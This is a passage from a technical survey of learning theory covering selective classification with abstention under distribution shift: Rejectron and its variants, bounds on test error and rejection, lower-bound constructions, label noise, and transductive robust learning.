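The four-point example of Kalai and Kanade shows the same failure. A line through the origin always separates a point from its opposite, so no such line puts ±u on one side and ±v on the other. But if c gives ±u the same labels as h and swaps the labels of ±v, Rejectron can reject ±v and keep ±u. Kalai and Kanade fix the simple method by first dividing the inputs by the label h gives them. Among inputs that h labels 0, c disagrees with h exactly where c outputs 1, so a single classifier from C can mark the region to reject.

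Replacing C with a class flexible enough to pick out any set of points would let the classifier memorize the test set and reject all of it, even if Q equals P. Disagreements between members of C are more flexible than C itself, but a finite VC dimension still limits them.

*Beyond Perturbations* and the later thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) both say that the simple method may be adequate in some applications, and both use a version of it in their experiments. The theoretical guarantees, however, require the search for disagreements.

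### URejectron

Rejectron needs the training labels to obtain h. Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unsupervised version, URejectron, which needs only the training and test inputs and outputs only S. It searches for a pair of classifiers, c and c′, that agree on the training points and disagree on many accepted test points. The score is the same as before, with c′ in place of h. URejectron rejects every input on which the pair disagrees and repeats until no pair scores above ε. The earlier argument also shows that this takes at most 1/ε rounds.

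URejectron trains a classifier to separate training points from test points, choosing it from the class of disagreements. Each member of this class outputs 1 where some pair of classifiers c and c′ differ and 0 where they agree. The artificial dataset for this training contains Λ copies of each training point, labeled 0, and one copy of each accepted test point, labeled 1.

The learner can train h separately, before or after choosing S. If h is in C and fits the training data, URejectron includes h and f among the pairs it considers. Once no pair scores above ε, the examples in S on which h and f disagree make up at most a share ε of the test set. This holds for every f in C at once, so a hospital could use the same S for several classifiers that detect different diseases in the same scans, if C contains the correct rule for each disease.

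The search doesn't use labels, so S can also be used with a classifier that has more than two classes. Goldwasser and colleagues use a simplified, one-round URejectron with classifiers that distinguish eight handwritten letters. Their theorem covers only two-class classifiers h produced by an ERM for C.

One drawback is that URejectron needs a stronger ERM, which must handle disagreements between two members of C. For halfspaces in the plane, this ERM has to find the best pair of lines instead of the best single line.

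The other drawback is that URejectron may reject more test points than Rejectron. In the example with 20 training points labeled 0, let c cover the 6 test points in one gap and c′ the 4 in another. They agree on all training points and disagree on 10 test points, for a score of 0.5. The next pair covers the two groups of 3 and scores 0.3. The best remaining pair covers 3 points and scores 0.15, so URejectron stops. It has rejected 16 of the 20 test points, whereas Rejectron rejects 6 when h is the empty interval.

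Some of this caution is necessary if S has to work with any h that fits the data. If h were an interval around the group of 4 and f an interval around the group of 6, h would be wrong on all 10. Rejectron can use the fact that h is the empty interval.

Other rejections are needless for every h. Suppose the training points at 3 and 5 both have the label 1, and many test points but no training points lie between them. Any interval that contains 3 and 5 also contains everything in between, so these test points must have the label 1, and Rejectron answers on all of them. URejectron can pair the empty interval with a short interval around the test points. Both intervals give 3 and 5 the wrong label, but they agree on the training points and disagree on the test points, so URejectron rejects the test points. The halfspace figure also includes a group that only URejectron rejects.

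### Sequences of actions

*Learning When to Stop* applies Rejectron's idea to a learner that must take a series of actions, such as a self-driving car. The learner receives the situations an expert encountered and the actions the expert took in the training environment, but only the situations the expert encountered in the test environment. It picks a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) that matches all the training demonstrations, and a set of other matching policies called validators. The learner follows its policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops.

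The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, judges a sequence as a whole. Running Rejectron separately at each of the H steps would require about H² times as much data for the resulting guarantee. SeqRejectron needs some validator to disagree no later than the policy's first departure from the expert, because up to that point the policy has acted exactly as the expert would.

Rejectron adds classifiers to its list one at a time, while SeqRejectron draws small sets of validators at random from a distribution it computes using the unlabeled test sequences. For any policy that could be the expert's, a randomly drawn set stops too late on at most a fraction ρ of these sequences on average. When policies always choose the same action in the same situation, sets of about 1/ρ validators are enough, regardless of the length of the sequences or the number of policies the learner considers. SeqRejectron draws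 several such sets to make a late stop less likely, and it stops as soon as any validator in them disagrees.

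## How low can error and rejection be at the same time?

Lowering Rejectron's ε reduces errors but can increase rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues prove how low both can be at the same time, and that for some classes no learner can improve on their rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

### The transductive guarantee

For the transductive game with n training examples and n test examples, let

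ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of C, and run Rejectron with ε = ε*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples and the honest test examples z, two limits hold for every test set the adversary could submit. The learner mislabels at most a share ε* of the test set, and at most a share ε* of z falls outside S. The second limit also covers false rejections.

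For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, log₂ 2n is about 17.6 and ε* is about 5.9%. Nearly all of this comes from the square-root term. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million would raise ε* by less than 0.02 percentage points.

If nobody tampers with the test set, the learner can answer on every example, and Kalai and Kanade bound its test error by (d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.18% for the same d, n and δ. Allowing arbitrary test examples makes the error bound about 33 times as large, and the learner may also reject 5.9% of the honest examples.

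### Why the errors stay below ε

The true rule f is always among the candidates that Rejectron scores. Both f and h fit the training labels, so they agree on the training points and f incurs no penalty there. Its score therefore equals the share of the test set that h would mislabel if Rejectron stopped now. If that share exceeds ε, the best score does too, and Rejectron must continue.

This argument doesn't use probability. It holds for every training sample and test set, whatever n and d are. Only the limit on rejection depends on the sample size and the richness of the class, and only that limit can fail by chance.

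### Why few honest examples are rejected

The region that Rejectron rejects never contains any of the n training examples. We need to show that it then contains few members of z. The training examples and z both come from P, so we can imagine drawing 2n points first and then splitting them at random into a training half and an honest test half.

If a fixed region contains s of the 2n points, Rejectron could reject it only if all s points landed in the test half. The first point does so with probability 1/2. Given that, the second does so with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is slightly less, and so on. The chance that all s points land there is therefore at most 2⁻ˢ, which is less than one in a million for s = 20.

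Rejectron picks its region after seeing the data, and the adversary influences the choice, so the proof has to cover every region that could result. There may be infinitely many, but the proof can treat regions as the same if they contain the same points out of the 2n. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2n)ᵈ ways. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is about 10⁵³, while the number of conceivable labelings, 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, has more than 60,000 digits.

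The classifier h and the T classifiers that Rejectron finds determine the rejected region. There are at most (2n)ᵈ possibilities for each of these T + 1 classifiers, hence at most (2n) to the power d(T + 1) regions. The probability that any of them misses the training half and contains s or more points of the test half is at most this number times 2⁻ˢ. It is no more than δ if

s = d(T + 1) · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ).

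Rejectron runs for at most 1/ε rounds, so T + 1 is at most 2/ε. Substituting this and dividing by n gives the limit on the share of z that Rejectron rejects:

(2d/(εn)) · log₂ 2n + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With ε = ε*, this is at most ε*, which completes the proof.

The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows z. With probability at least 1 − δ over the 2n points, no region of this kind contains too much of z while containing none of the training half. In that case, the adversary can influence which region Rejectron chooses, but none of the regions it can choose contains too much of z. The unsupervised version, URejectron, has the same guarantee. It adds two classifiers per round, for a total of at most 2/ε, which is also the limit in the proof for Rejectron.

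### How d/n becomes √(d/n)

In ordinary learning, a single classifier from C has to generalize from the training data to new data, and its error is of order d/n, ignoring logarithms. Rejectron's region combines up to about 1/ε such classifiers, so its complexity is of order d/ε and the bound on the rejection rate is of order d/(εn). The bounds on error and rejection are equal when ε = d/(εn), which gives ε = √(d/n).

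An operator doesn't have to make them equal. Halving ε roughly doubles the limit on rejection. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 the options include:

| Limit on test error | Limit on rejection of honest examples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35.2% |
| 2% | 17.6% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.8% |

Getting both error and rejection down to 1% takes about 4.6 million training examples and as many test examples. Ordinary learning needs about 15,000 training examples for 1% error, according to Kalai and Kanade's bound.

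Most of this error and rejection would remain even if the learner knew P and Q exactly. It could then use the ideal set S*, which keeps the rejection rate on P to at most ε and the test error to at most the error of h on P divided by ε. If h has an error of 0.18% on P, both limits are about 4.2% when ε is about 4.2%. Rejectron's proof gives nearly the same limits if we count the classifiers exactly instead of rounding T + 1 up to 2/ε. With ε = 4.3%, there are at most 23 rounds and 24 classifiers, and the limit on rejection is 4.2%.

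Later learners face the same tradeoff between error and rejection. Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit rejection to η and test error to (λ + e)/η, where e is the classifier's error on the training distribution and λ allows for imperfect labels. For learners that imitate an expert's actions, *Learning When to Stop* proves a rate of order √(log N/n) when the learner chooses among N deterministic policies. The rate applies both to stopping in the training environment and to the extra cost in the test environment, relative to the highest possible cost, and is tight up to logarithmic factors. If policies may act at random, a learner that must output a policy from the given class needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ labeled demonstrations, even when there is only one action to take.

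### Future draws from Q

For future draws from Q, the PQ theorem uses natural logarithms and larger constants:

ε* = √((8d/n) · ln 2n) + (8/n) · ln(16/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the test error on Q is at most 2ε*. For the same d, n and δ as before, the limits are about 9.9% and 19.9%.

The constants are larger because the proof needs an additional step. Rejectron ensures that h mislabels at most a share ε of the test examples in hand, but these are only a sample from Q. Rejectron also used that sample to choose S, so S might fit the sample better than Q. The proof therefore counts the possible sets S again, about (2n)^(d/ε) of them, and shows that, with high probability, none of them has error at most ε on the sample but more than 2ε on Q.

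That count grows as ε shrinks, and the argument fails once ε is below the order of √(d/n). The PQ theorem therefore covers accepting more errors in return for fewer rejections, but not the reverse. Setting ε to 1% with 100,000 examples still limits errors in the current test set to 1%, but that limit isn't guaranteed for the next batch from Q unless the operator runs Rejectron again on that batch.

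### Classes with a very large VC dimension

Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions. With d = 1,000,000, the transductive ε* is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, until n reaches about 53 million. Lowering it to 10% takes about 6.7 billion training examples and as many test examples.

Ordinary learning has a similar problem, since its bound is vacuous with fewer than about 26 million examples for the same d. Networks often perform much better than such bounds guarantee, so a vacuous bound does not mean that Rejectron would fail in practice.

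Rejectron rejects the whole test set in the first round, though, if the training and test points are all different and C can label them in every possible way. Some c then agrees with h on every training point and disagrees with it on every test point.

The limit on errors still holds in such a class, because its proof doesn't use d. An operator can still measure the rejection rate on spare training examples, but has no guarantee beforehand that it will be low. The limit on errors still requires that C contain f and that the ERM find the best classifier in C. Nobody can normally verify either condition for a large network.

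### A problem on which every learner must lose

To show that √(d/n) is unavoidable, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a problem in which abstaining is about as bad as answering. The inputs are the positive integers, and C contains every function that equals 1 on exactly d integers and 0 elsewhere. The VC dimension of C is d, since these functions can label d integers in any way but cannot label d + 1 integers all 1.

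P is uniform on the integers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform on the integers from 1 to k, where k = √(8dn). The d integers with label 1 are placed at random between 1 and k. The learner sees n labeled draws from P, so any given integer appears in its training data with probability at most 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, the training data omits at least half of the k integers and at least half of the integers with label 1.

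The unseen integers up to k all look alike to the learner, so it gains nothing by treating some differently from others. It has three choices.

- If it rejects them, it rejects at least k/2 integers, each with probability 1/(8n) under P. The rejection rate on P is at least k/(16n) = √(d/(32n)).
- If it labels them 0, it is wrong on at least d/2 integers, each with probability 1/k under Q. The test error is at least d/(2k), which is again √(d/(32n)).
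- If it labels them 1, it is wrong on at least k/2 − d integers. For n ≥ 2d, the test error is at least 1/4.

The unfavorable draw has probability at least 1/2, so the expected sum of rejection rate and test error is at least ½√(d/(32n)) for every learner.

The value of k balances the first two choices. With a smaller k, rejecting the affected integers would add little to the rejection rate under P, because they would be a tiny part of P. With a larger k, answering 0 would cause few errors under Q, because the 1s would be a tiny part of Q. Kalai and Kanade attribute the difficulty to inputs like these, which are rare under P but still common enough that rejecting them would noticeably raise the rejection rate.

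With d = 10 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 integers and Q covers the first 2,828. The learner typically has not seen about 2,500 of those 2,828, including about nine of the ten labeled 1. Rejecting these unseen integers means rejecting 0.31% of P, and labeling them 0 gives a test error of 0.31%. If the test inputs came from P instead, labeling every unseen integer 0 would mislabel about nine of the 800,000, an error of 0.001%. With the same training data, changing the test inputs from P to Q makes the learner's best result almost 300 times worse.

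No amount of unlabeled test data can help here. P and Q are the same whichever integers have the label 1, so a learner that knows both distributions can generate unlimited test inputs itself, and these contain no information about the labels. That information has to come from labeled examples, and achieving a total of ε takes on the order of d/ε² of them.

The same argument applies to any class that contains these functions. For example, intervals on the integers include every function that equals 1 at a single integer, so the bound with d = 1 applies to them. The proof uses a different P and Q for each n, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a single fixed pair would give a stronger result. Their construction does not show whether, for any one fixed pair, the total eventually falls faster than √(d/n).

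### Why the test set must be large too

A second construction shows that the transductive game also requires many test examples. Suppose the number of test examples, m, is smaller than n. P is again uniform on the integers from 1 to 8n, but now the d integers with label 1 can lie anywhere in that range.

The adversary looks for integers that don't occur in the training data. It takes about √(md) of these with label 0 from the honest test examples z, and adds about d/2 with label 1. It submits the same number of copies of each and fills any remaining places with an integer outside the range of P.

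For example, let d = 10, n = 100,000 and m = 1,000. The adversary picks 100 integers with label 0 and 5 with label 1, and submits nine copies of each. The learner cannot tell the two groups apart. If it rejects all 105 integers, it rejects 100 of the 1,000 honest examples, or 10%. If it answers 0 for all of them, it makes 45 errors, or 4.5%. If it answers 1, it makes 900 errors. The adversary can nearly always do this, so no learner can expect a total of error and rejection much below 4.5%.

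More training data would not change this. The adversary could use the same plan for a larger n if P were spread over more integers. An operator who classifies images in batches of 1,000 therefore cannot make up for the small batches with a huge training set.

For m test examples and n training examples, the general lower bound is of order the larger of √(d/m) and √(d/n). Keeping the total of error and rejection to ε therefore requires on the order of d/ε² examples of each kind. This settles the question only for the transductive game. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether PQ learning is possible with far fewer unlabeled test examples, since in that setting Q cannot depend on the particular honest examples drawn.

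### The gap between the two bounds

The upper and lower bounds have the same rate but very different values. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the transductive theorem limits the total of error and rejection to 11.9%. The first lower bound also applies to this game, because the adversary can ignore z and submit draws from Q, but it only guarantees a total of at least 0.09%. The upper bound is about 130 times as large, with a factor of about 4 from the logarithm and 32 from the constants. For PQ learning, the ratio is about 340.

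Some of the gap comes from cautious steps in the lower bound, since a direct count in the same example gave about 0.3%. The upper bound is also loose, as the exact count of classifiers showed. The best achievable total for this d and n is therefore between a few tenths of a percent and about 9%, so an operator can't tell from these bounds whether 100,000 examples are enough for a given purpose. These figures apply when the labels are perfect and the adversary may submit anything. Label noise at rate η adds a barrier of order √η. A faster rate is possible if the adversary is limited to known perturbations.

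### Charging a fixed price for abstention

When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the best possible expected error of a learner that always answers is of order d/n, with no logarithmic factor. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) restates this result and studies learners that may abstain for a fixed penalty. For any fixed class of finite VC dimension and any fixed penalty, the best expected loss still falls like 1/n, so abstention alone does not produce the square root.

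Kalai and Kanade show that a rate of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, is possible for arbitrary test examples too, under a different loss that counts 1 for each wrong answer and α, a fixed number between 0 and 1, for each abstention on the test set. Their learner considers every classifier in C that fits the training data, since any of them might be f. It then chooses its abstentions to minimize the largest possible loss.

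One possible choice is to abstain on exactly the examples that the adversary replaced. The learner doesn't know which ones these are, but it minimizes over all choices, so its worst-case cost is no higher than the worst-case cost of that one. If the adversary replaces a share γ of the test set, the average cost per test example is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

αγ + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

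Suppose α = 0.1 and the adversary replaces 30% of the test set. With the same d, n and δ as before, the cost is at most 3% + 0.36%, or about 3.4%. Rejectron's guarantee, with the most favorable ε, bounds the same cost at 6.8%.

This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the loss leaves out honest examples that the adversary removed. If the adversary replaces the entire test set, the learner can abstain everywhere for a loss of α, whereas the transductive game would also count every member of z outside S against it. But the limit on errors now grows with the number of examples the adversary replaces. With α = 0.1, an adversary who replaces everything could cause errors on up to about 10.4% of the test set, compared with 5.9% for Rejectron. Lowering α reduces this figure but permits more abstentions on honest examples.

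For random draws from Q, Kalai and Kanade prove a similar bound on the expected cost, with the total variation distance between P and Q in place of γ. They cannot guarantee this bound for nearly every test set because the number of unfamiliar inputs varies between samples. In some problems, this variation alone adds an amount of order α/√n to the cost, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

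## What happens when labels are noisy or no classifier is perfect?

The bounds so far assume that the true labeling rule belongs to C and that every training label is correct. Ordinary learning needs neither assumption. If the best classifier in C has error η, an ERM with enough data finds one whose error is close to η, without abstaining. But if the test inputs are arbitrary, error and rejection can total on the order of √η, however much data the learner has.

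### One classifier that is good on both distributions

Each training example is now an input paired with its label, drawn from one distribution, and each test example is a pair drawn from another. If the two distributions were unrelated, the training labels would carry no information about the test labels. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that some classifier g in C mislabels at most a fraction η of examples from each distribution, and that the learner knows η but not g. They call this setting semi-agnostic, and their full analysis allows a separate noise rate η̃ for the test distribution.

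An example shows that √η is unavoidable. The class C contains the functions that equal 1 at a single integer and 0 elsewhere. The training distribution gives probability η/2 to each integer from 1 to k, where k is √(2/η) rounded down, and puts the remaining probability on k + 1. All training labels are 0. The test inputs are uniform on the integers from 1 to k, and one of these integers, chosen at random, has label 1. The function g that equals 1 at that integer is wrong on η/2 of the training distribution and never wrong on the test distribution.

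The training data and the unlabeled test data look the same no matter which integer has the label 1. For η = 1%, k is 14, and the learner has three choices.

- If it rejects all 14 integers, its rejection rate on the training distribution is 14 × 0.5% = 7%.
- If it labels them all 0, it mislabels one in 14, a test error of 7.1%.
- If it labels them all 1, its test error is 93%.

After some rounding, the general lower bound on the expected total of error and rejection is √(η/8), or 3.5% for η = 1%. The construction uses only half the noise the model allows. With ten integers of probability 1% each, either rejecting them all or labeling them all 0 gives a total of 10%, so the lowest achievable total for η = 1% is at least √η.

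The ten integers make up 10% of the training distribution and the whole test distribution. Each is ten times as common in the test data, so a mistake on 1% of the training distribution becomes a mistake on 10% of the test distribution. An adversary could magnify the mistake further by using fewer integers, but the learner could then reject them all while rejecting less of the training distribution.

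The same tradeoff produced the rate √(d/n) for perfect labels, where more training data reduces the share of P on which h may be wrong. More data doesn't help here, because the training labels at the crucial integer are always 0 and the test label is 1. The labeling rule can thus change between training and test in the semi-agnostic model, as long as some g remains nearly right on both.

### Rejectron with a smaller weight

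With noisy labels, h and g may disagree on some training points. Under the usual weight, Λ = n + 1, one such disagreement gives g a negative score, so Rejectron can stop even though h and g disagree on much of the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore lower Λ. With Λ = 10, a candidate that disagrees with h on one training point still gets a positive score if it disagrees with h on more than ten test points.

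Suppose g mislabels a share η of the training sample. Since h minimizes training error, it also mislabels at most a share η, so the two disagree on at most a share 2η. This disagreement lowers the score of g by at most 2Λη. When Rejectron stops, no score exceeds ε, so h and g disagree on accepted points that make up at most ε + 2Λη of the test set. If g mislabels a share η̃ of the test set, the test error of h on accepted points is at most ε + 2Λη + η̃, measured as a share of the whole test set.

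Rejectron may now reject training points, but no more than a share 1/Λ of them. This limit holds because every round removes a share of the test set at least Λ times the share of the training set it removes, and the shares removed from the test set cannot add up to more than 1. A larger Λ lowers this limit but raises the limit on errors. With Λ near 1/√η, both limits are of order √η.

For future draws, the proof loses some constant factors. With unlimited data, the limits are 8Λη + 2η̃ on test error and 2/Λ on rejection. Goldwasser and colleagues choose Λ = 1/√(8η), which gives

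test error ≤ 2√(2η) + 2η̃ and rejection rate ≤ 4√(2η).

For η = 1%, the first limit is 28% plus twice the test noise, and the second is 57%. When the training and test noise are both 1%, other values of Λ give the following limits.

| Λ | Limit on test error | Limit on rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 22% | 80% |
| 3.5 | 30% | 57% |
| 5 | 42% | 40% |
| 10 | 82% | 20% |

The upper and lower bounds are both of order √η, but they differ by a large constant factor. Without test noise, the two upper bounds add up to 85% for η = 1%, which is 24 times the published lower bound of 3.5% and more than eight times the 10% from the ten-integer example. The upper bound on rejection is uninformative once η exceeds 3.1%. A total of 10% is guaranteed only if g mislabels no more than about one training example in 7,200.

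Finite samples make this worse. The theorem adds 4ε* to each limit, where

ε* = 4√((d ln 2n + ln(48/δ))/n).

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, that is another 57 percentage points. Reducing this to one point takes about 550 million training examples and as many test examples.

The operator also needs to know the noise rate η to choose Λ well, whereas ordinary ERM doesn't use it. If the operator sets Λ for 1% noise and the true rate is 2%, the training-noise part of the error limit rises from 28% to 57%. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially hard on tasks where even the best available classifier makes a fair number of mistakes.

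### A sharper limit from 2026

Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate the kinds of noise that these limits combine. They compare the learner with the classifier in C whose training and test errors have the smallest sum, λ. Let λ_train and λ_test be its two errors, let opt be the lowest training error of any classifier in C, and let r be the rejection rate that the operator permits (they write η for this rate). Their learner rejects at most a share r of the training distribution, and its test error is at most

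λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/r + ε.

The learner's classifier has a training error close to opt, so it disagrees with the comparison classifier on at most about λ_train + opt of the training distribution. The learner chooses S so that, within S, this disagreement is at most about 1/r times as common in the test data as in the training data. The comparison classifier's test errors then add λ_test. The bound therefore multiplies training noise by 1/r, but not test noise. A learner that knew both distributions of inputs and answered on the ideal set S* would get the same bound.

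The best earlier guarantee, from Goel and colleagues, was an unspecified constant times λ/r, so it multiplied the test noise as well. Suppose the comparison classifier fits the training distribution perfectly and mislabels 2% of the test distribution. At a permitted rejection rate of 10%, the new limit is 2% and the earlier one is 20% times the constant. The improvement applies even to linear separators with Gaussian training inputs.

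The new limits on test error are also much lower than Rejectron's. Suppose λ_train, λ_test and opt are all 1%. With 20% rejection permitted, the new limit is 1% + 2%/0.2 = 11%, compared with 82% in the table. With 14% permitted, it is about 15%. The operator can choose r without knowing how noisy the labels are. But the result requires a known, well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a class that low-degree polynomials approximate well, whereas Rejectron's theorem holds for any distribution.

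The division by r is unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* states that no learner with a rejection rate of at most r can guarantee a test error below a constant times λ/r, even with unlimited data and computing time. In a variant of the integer example, 20 integers have probability 1% each in training, and the test inputs are uniform over them. A learner that may reject 10% of the training distribution can reject at most ten of these integers. At least half the time, it accepts the integer with the label 1, and if it labels all the accepted integers 0, its test error is 5%. The formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives a limit of 1%/0.1 = 10% here, since opt and λ_test are zero.

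An operator who knows λ can allow a rejection rate near √λ, which makes both error and rejection of order √λ. The integer construction of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that no learner can improve on this order in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say their bound is tight in some cases, including that construction, but may be improvable in others, even if only by slow algorithms.

### Random label flips

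The √η barrier depends on training labels that are consistently wrong at some inputs. Random errors are less harmful. In the Massart noise model, the true rule f belongs to C, and each input x has its own probability η(x) of receiving the wrong label. An adversary may choose these probabilities, but none may exceed a bound η below one half, so the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at every input.

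As a result, f has the lowest error in C even when measured on noisy labels. The noisy label at x differs from f(x) with probability η(x), so a classifier that disagrees with f at x has error probability 1 − η(x) there. This is higher than f's by 1 − 2η(x), which is at least 1 − 2η. So if a classifier disagrees with f on a share e of P, its noisy error exceeds that of f by at least (1 − 2η)e. With enough noisy data, an ERM finds a classifier whose noisy error is almost as low as that of f, so this classifier must agree with f on almost all of P.

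Goldwasser and colleagues use this to clean the labels before running Rejectron.

1. Draw N additional noisy examples from P and run the ERM on them to get a classifier ĥ.
2. Discard the noisy labels of the n original training examples and give each the label that ĥ predicts.
3. Run Rejectron on the relabeled examples with the usual weight, n + 1.

If ĥ labels all n examples correctly, Rejectron receives perfect labels, so its earlier guarantee for future draws applies with a slightly larger logarithmic term. The test error here counts disagreements with f, not with noisy test labels.

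The method needs a great deal of data, because a single wrong label among the n could mislead Rejectron. To make that unlikely, ĥ must disagree with f on at most a share δ/(2n) of P. The proof uses the general bound for agnostic learning, under which the number of examples grows with the inverse square of the target error. This gives N of order

dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²),

apart from a small additional term. With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 20%, this is about 10¹⁴ examples, before any constant factor. The result therefore establishes that PQ learning is possible under Massart noise, but the procedure is not practical at this scale.

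### A fixed price for abstention

The square root in all these bounds comes from limiting rejection on the training distribution. Kalai and Kanade instead charge a fixed price α for each abstention on the test set. With perfect labels and random draws from Q, their bound on the expected cost per test example is

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

The second term is the ordinary bound for test inputs from P, so the shift adds at most the loss for abstaining times the distance between the two distributions.

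This bound can still be higher than necessary when familiar inputs merely become more common. For any k ≥ 1, Kalai and Kanade also prove a version that uses a distance D_k, the total amount by which Q(x) exceeds k · P(x). The first term becomes α · D_k, and the second is multiplied by k. In the mushroom example, the total variation distance is 0.91, but D₁₀ is 0.1, the share of the new species. With α = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound falls from 9.5% to 4.6%. The same algorithm satisfies the bound for every k, so the learner doesn't have to choose one.

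To minimize the worst-case cost, the algorithm adjusts the probability of abstaining on each test example. For given probabilities, the label-flipping step from Rejectron finds the classifier that would make the cost highest among those that fit the training data. More abstention would help where this classifier disagrees with h. The ellipsoid method, a standard optimization procedure, repeats this until the worst-case cost is within 1/n of the minimum. The learner knows everything in this problem, so it can do as well as if it had been told P and Q.

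The interval example with 20 training points, all labeled 0, shows how the result differs from Rejectron's. The 20 test points lie in gaps that hold 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of them, and h labels everything 0. With α = 0.3, the plan with the lowest worst-case loss is to abstain on three of the 6 points and one of the 4, and to answer 0 on the other sixteen. At most three answers can then be wrong, so the average loss is at most (4 × 0.3 + 3)/20 = 21%. Reducing the possible errors to two would require four more abstentions, which would add 1.2 to the total loss and remove only 1. Rejectron with ε = 0.2 rejects all 6 points in the largest gap and may make four errors, for an average loss of up to 29%.

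To handle a future input from Q, the learner substitutes it for one of the test examples and reruns the optimization, which gives a probability of abstaining on that input.

### Abstaining when predicting numbers

Kalai and Kanade also treat linear regression, where the learner predicts a number, such as the chance that a medical treatment will succeed. The training data may not include high-risk patients. Inputs are vectors of length at most 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1. Individual labels may be noisy, but the average label at each input is a linear function f of the input. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and f, so it can approach zero despite the noise.

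With noisy labels, the learner can't consider only functions that fit the data exactly, so it keeps every linear function whose predictions on the training inputs are close, on average, to those of the best-fitting function h. With high probability, f is among them. The learner then decides when to abstain by assuming the worst case among these functions, as in classification.

Flipping labels doesn't work in linear regression, because a numeric label has no opposite. The learner must instead find the linear function that differs most from h on the test inputs. Maximizing a squared difference is hard in general, but here the only two constraints are that the function's coefficients lie in a ball and that its predictions stay close to those of h on the training inputs. This is a Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time, so linear regression doesn't require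 assuming an ERM. The expected cost is at most α · TV(P, Q) plus a term of order log n/√n, which doesn't depend on the number of input features.

### How the price changes the problem

PQ learning limits errors on Q and rejections on P separately, while Kalai and Kanade's cost depends only on the test inputs. A guarantee of either kind implies one of the other kind, but the implied guarantee may be weaker. For example, since rej_Q is at most rej_P + TV(P, Q), a PQ learner's cost is at most α · TV(P, Q) plus a term of order √(d/n), which is weaker than the bound with d/n.

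For the opposite direction, Kalai and Kanade build an artificial test set in which a share √(d/n) of the inputs comes from Q and the rest from P, and they set α to about √(d/n). With d = 10 and n = 100,000, only 1% of the inputs come from Q. Abstaining on inputs from P now adds much more to the total loss because they make up almost the whole test set. Their bound then limits the expected sum of the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P to order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, as in PQ learning. They therefore regard the model with a fixed loss α for each abstention as stronger than PQ learning.

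Assigning a loss of α to each abstention also changes the effect of noise in the ten-integer example, where TV(P, Q) is 0.9. A learner that abstains on every test input has a loss of α, and one that labels them all 0 has a loss of 0.1. Whatever α is, the smaller of these two losses is at most 0.01 more than α · TV(P, Q). This excess is at most η, whereas the total of error and rejection in PQ learning was √η.

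The regression method suggests a way to get a similar result for classification in general. The learner could keep every classifier that disagrees with h on at most a 2η fraction of the training data. This would add a loss of order η, and finding the worst such classifier might be slow. Kalai and Kanade prove their classification bounds only for perfect labels, and write that it is unclear what the right agnostic model is.

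## Does the learner still need to abstain when the perturbations are known?

The learner doesn't need to abstain if the perturbations are small enough to keep the two classes apart. Suppose the adversary may replace an input x only with a member of a known set U(x). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) that a learner that sees the test batch can then label all of it with an error of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Their learner must know U, and some classifier in C must stay correct under changes about twice as large as the adversary's. Rejectron allows arbitrary test examples, but its error is of order √(d/n) and it also abstains.

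### A rule for labeling the whole batch

Nature draws n training examples and n honest test examples from P. The adversary knows everything the adversary in the transductive game knows, and replaces each honest test input x with some x′ in U(x). It may change the training inputs in the same way, but not their labels. The learner must label every x′, and makes an error when its label differs from that of the original x.

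The learner can work out which inputs might have been the original of x′. This set, written U⁻¹(x′), contains every x for which x′ belongs to U(x). If U(x) is the ball of radius γ around x, the possible originals are simply all inputs within γ of x′. The learner looks for a classifier h in C that meets two conditions:

- For each training input, h gives the correct label to all of its possible originals.
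- For each test input, h gives the input and all of its possible originals the same label, whatever that label is.

It then labels the test set with h. The second condition needs no test labels. On a line, it means that h must assign the same label to all points within γ of any given test input.

For neural networks, Montasser and colleagues suggest approximating this rule with adversarial training, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples. The network would learn to predict correctly around each training input and to keep its prediction constant around each test input.

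### Why few answers are wrong

The learner never sees the original x of a test input x′, but x is one of the possible originals, so h(x) = h(x′). Therefore h mislabels x′ exactly when it mislabels x. For the same reason, h is correct on every original training input, even if the adversary perturbed it.

What remains is an ordinary learning problem. A classifier in C makes no mistakes on n draws from P, and we want to know how many mistakes it makes on n further draws. The counting argument from the proof for Rejectron, applied to the at most (2n)ᵈ labelings that C can give the 2n points, limits the chance of more than εn mistakes to (2n)ᵈ · 2^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

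ε = (d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most ε for every choice of moves and every h that meets the two conditions.

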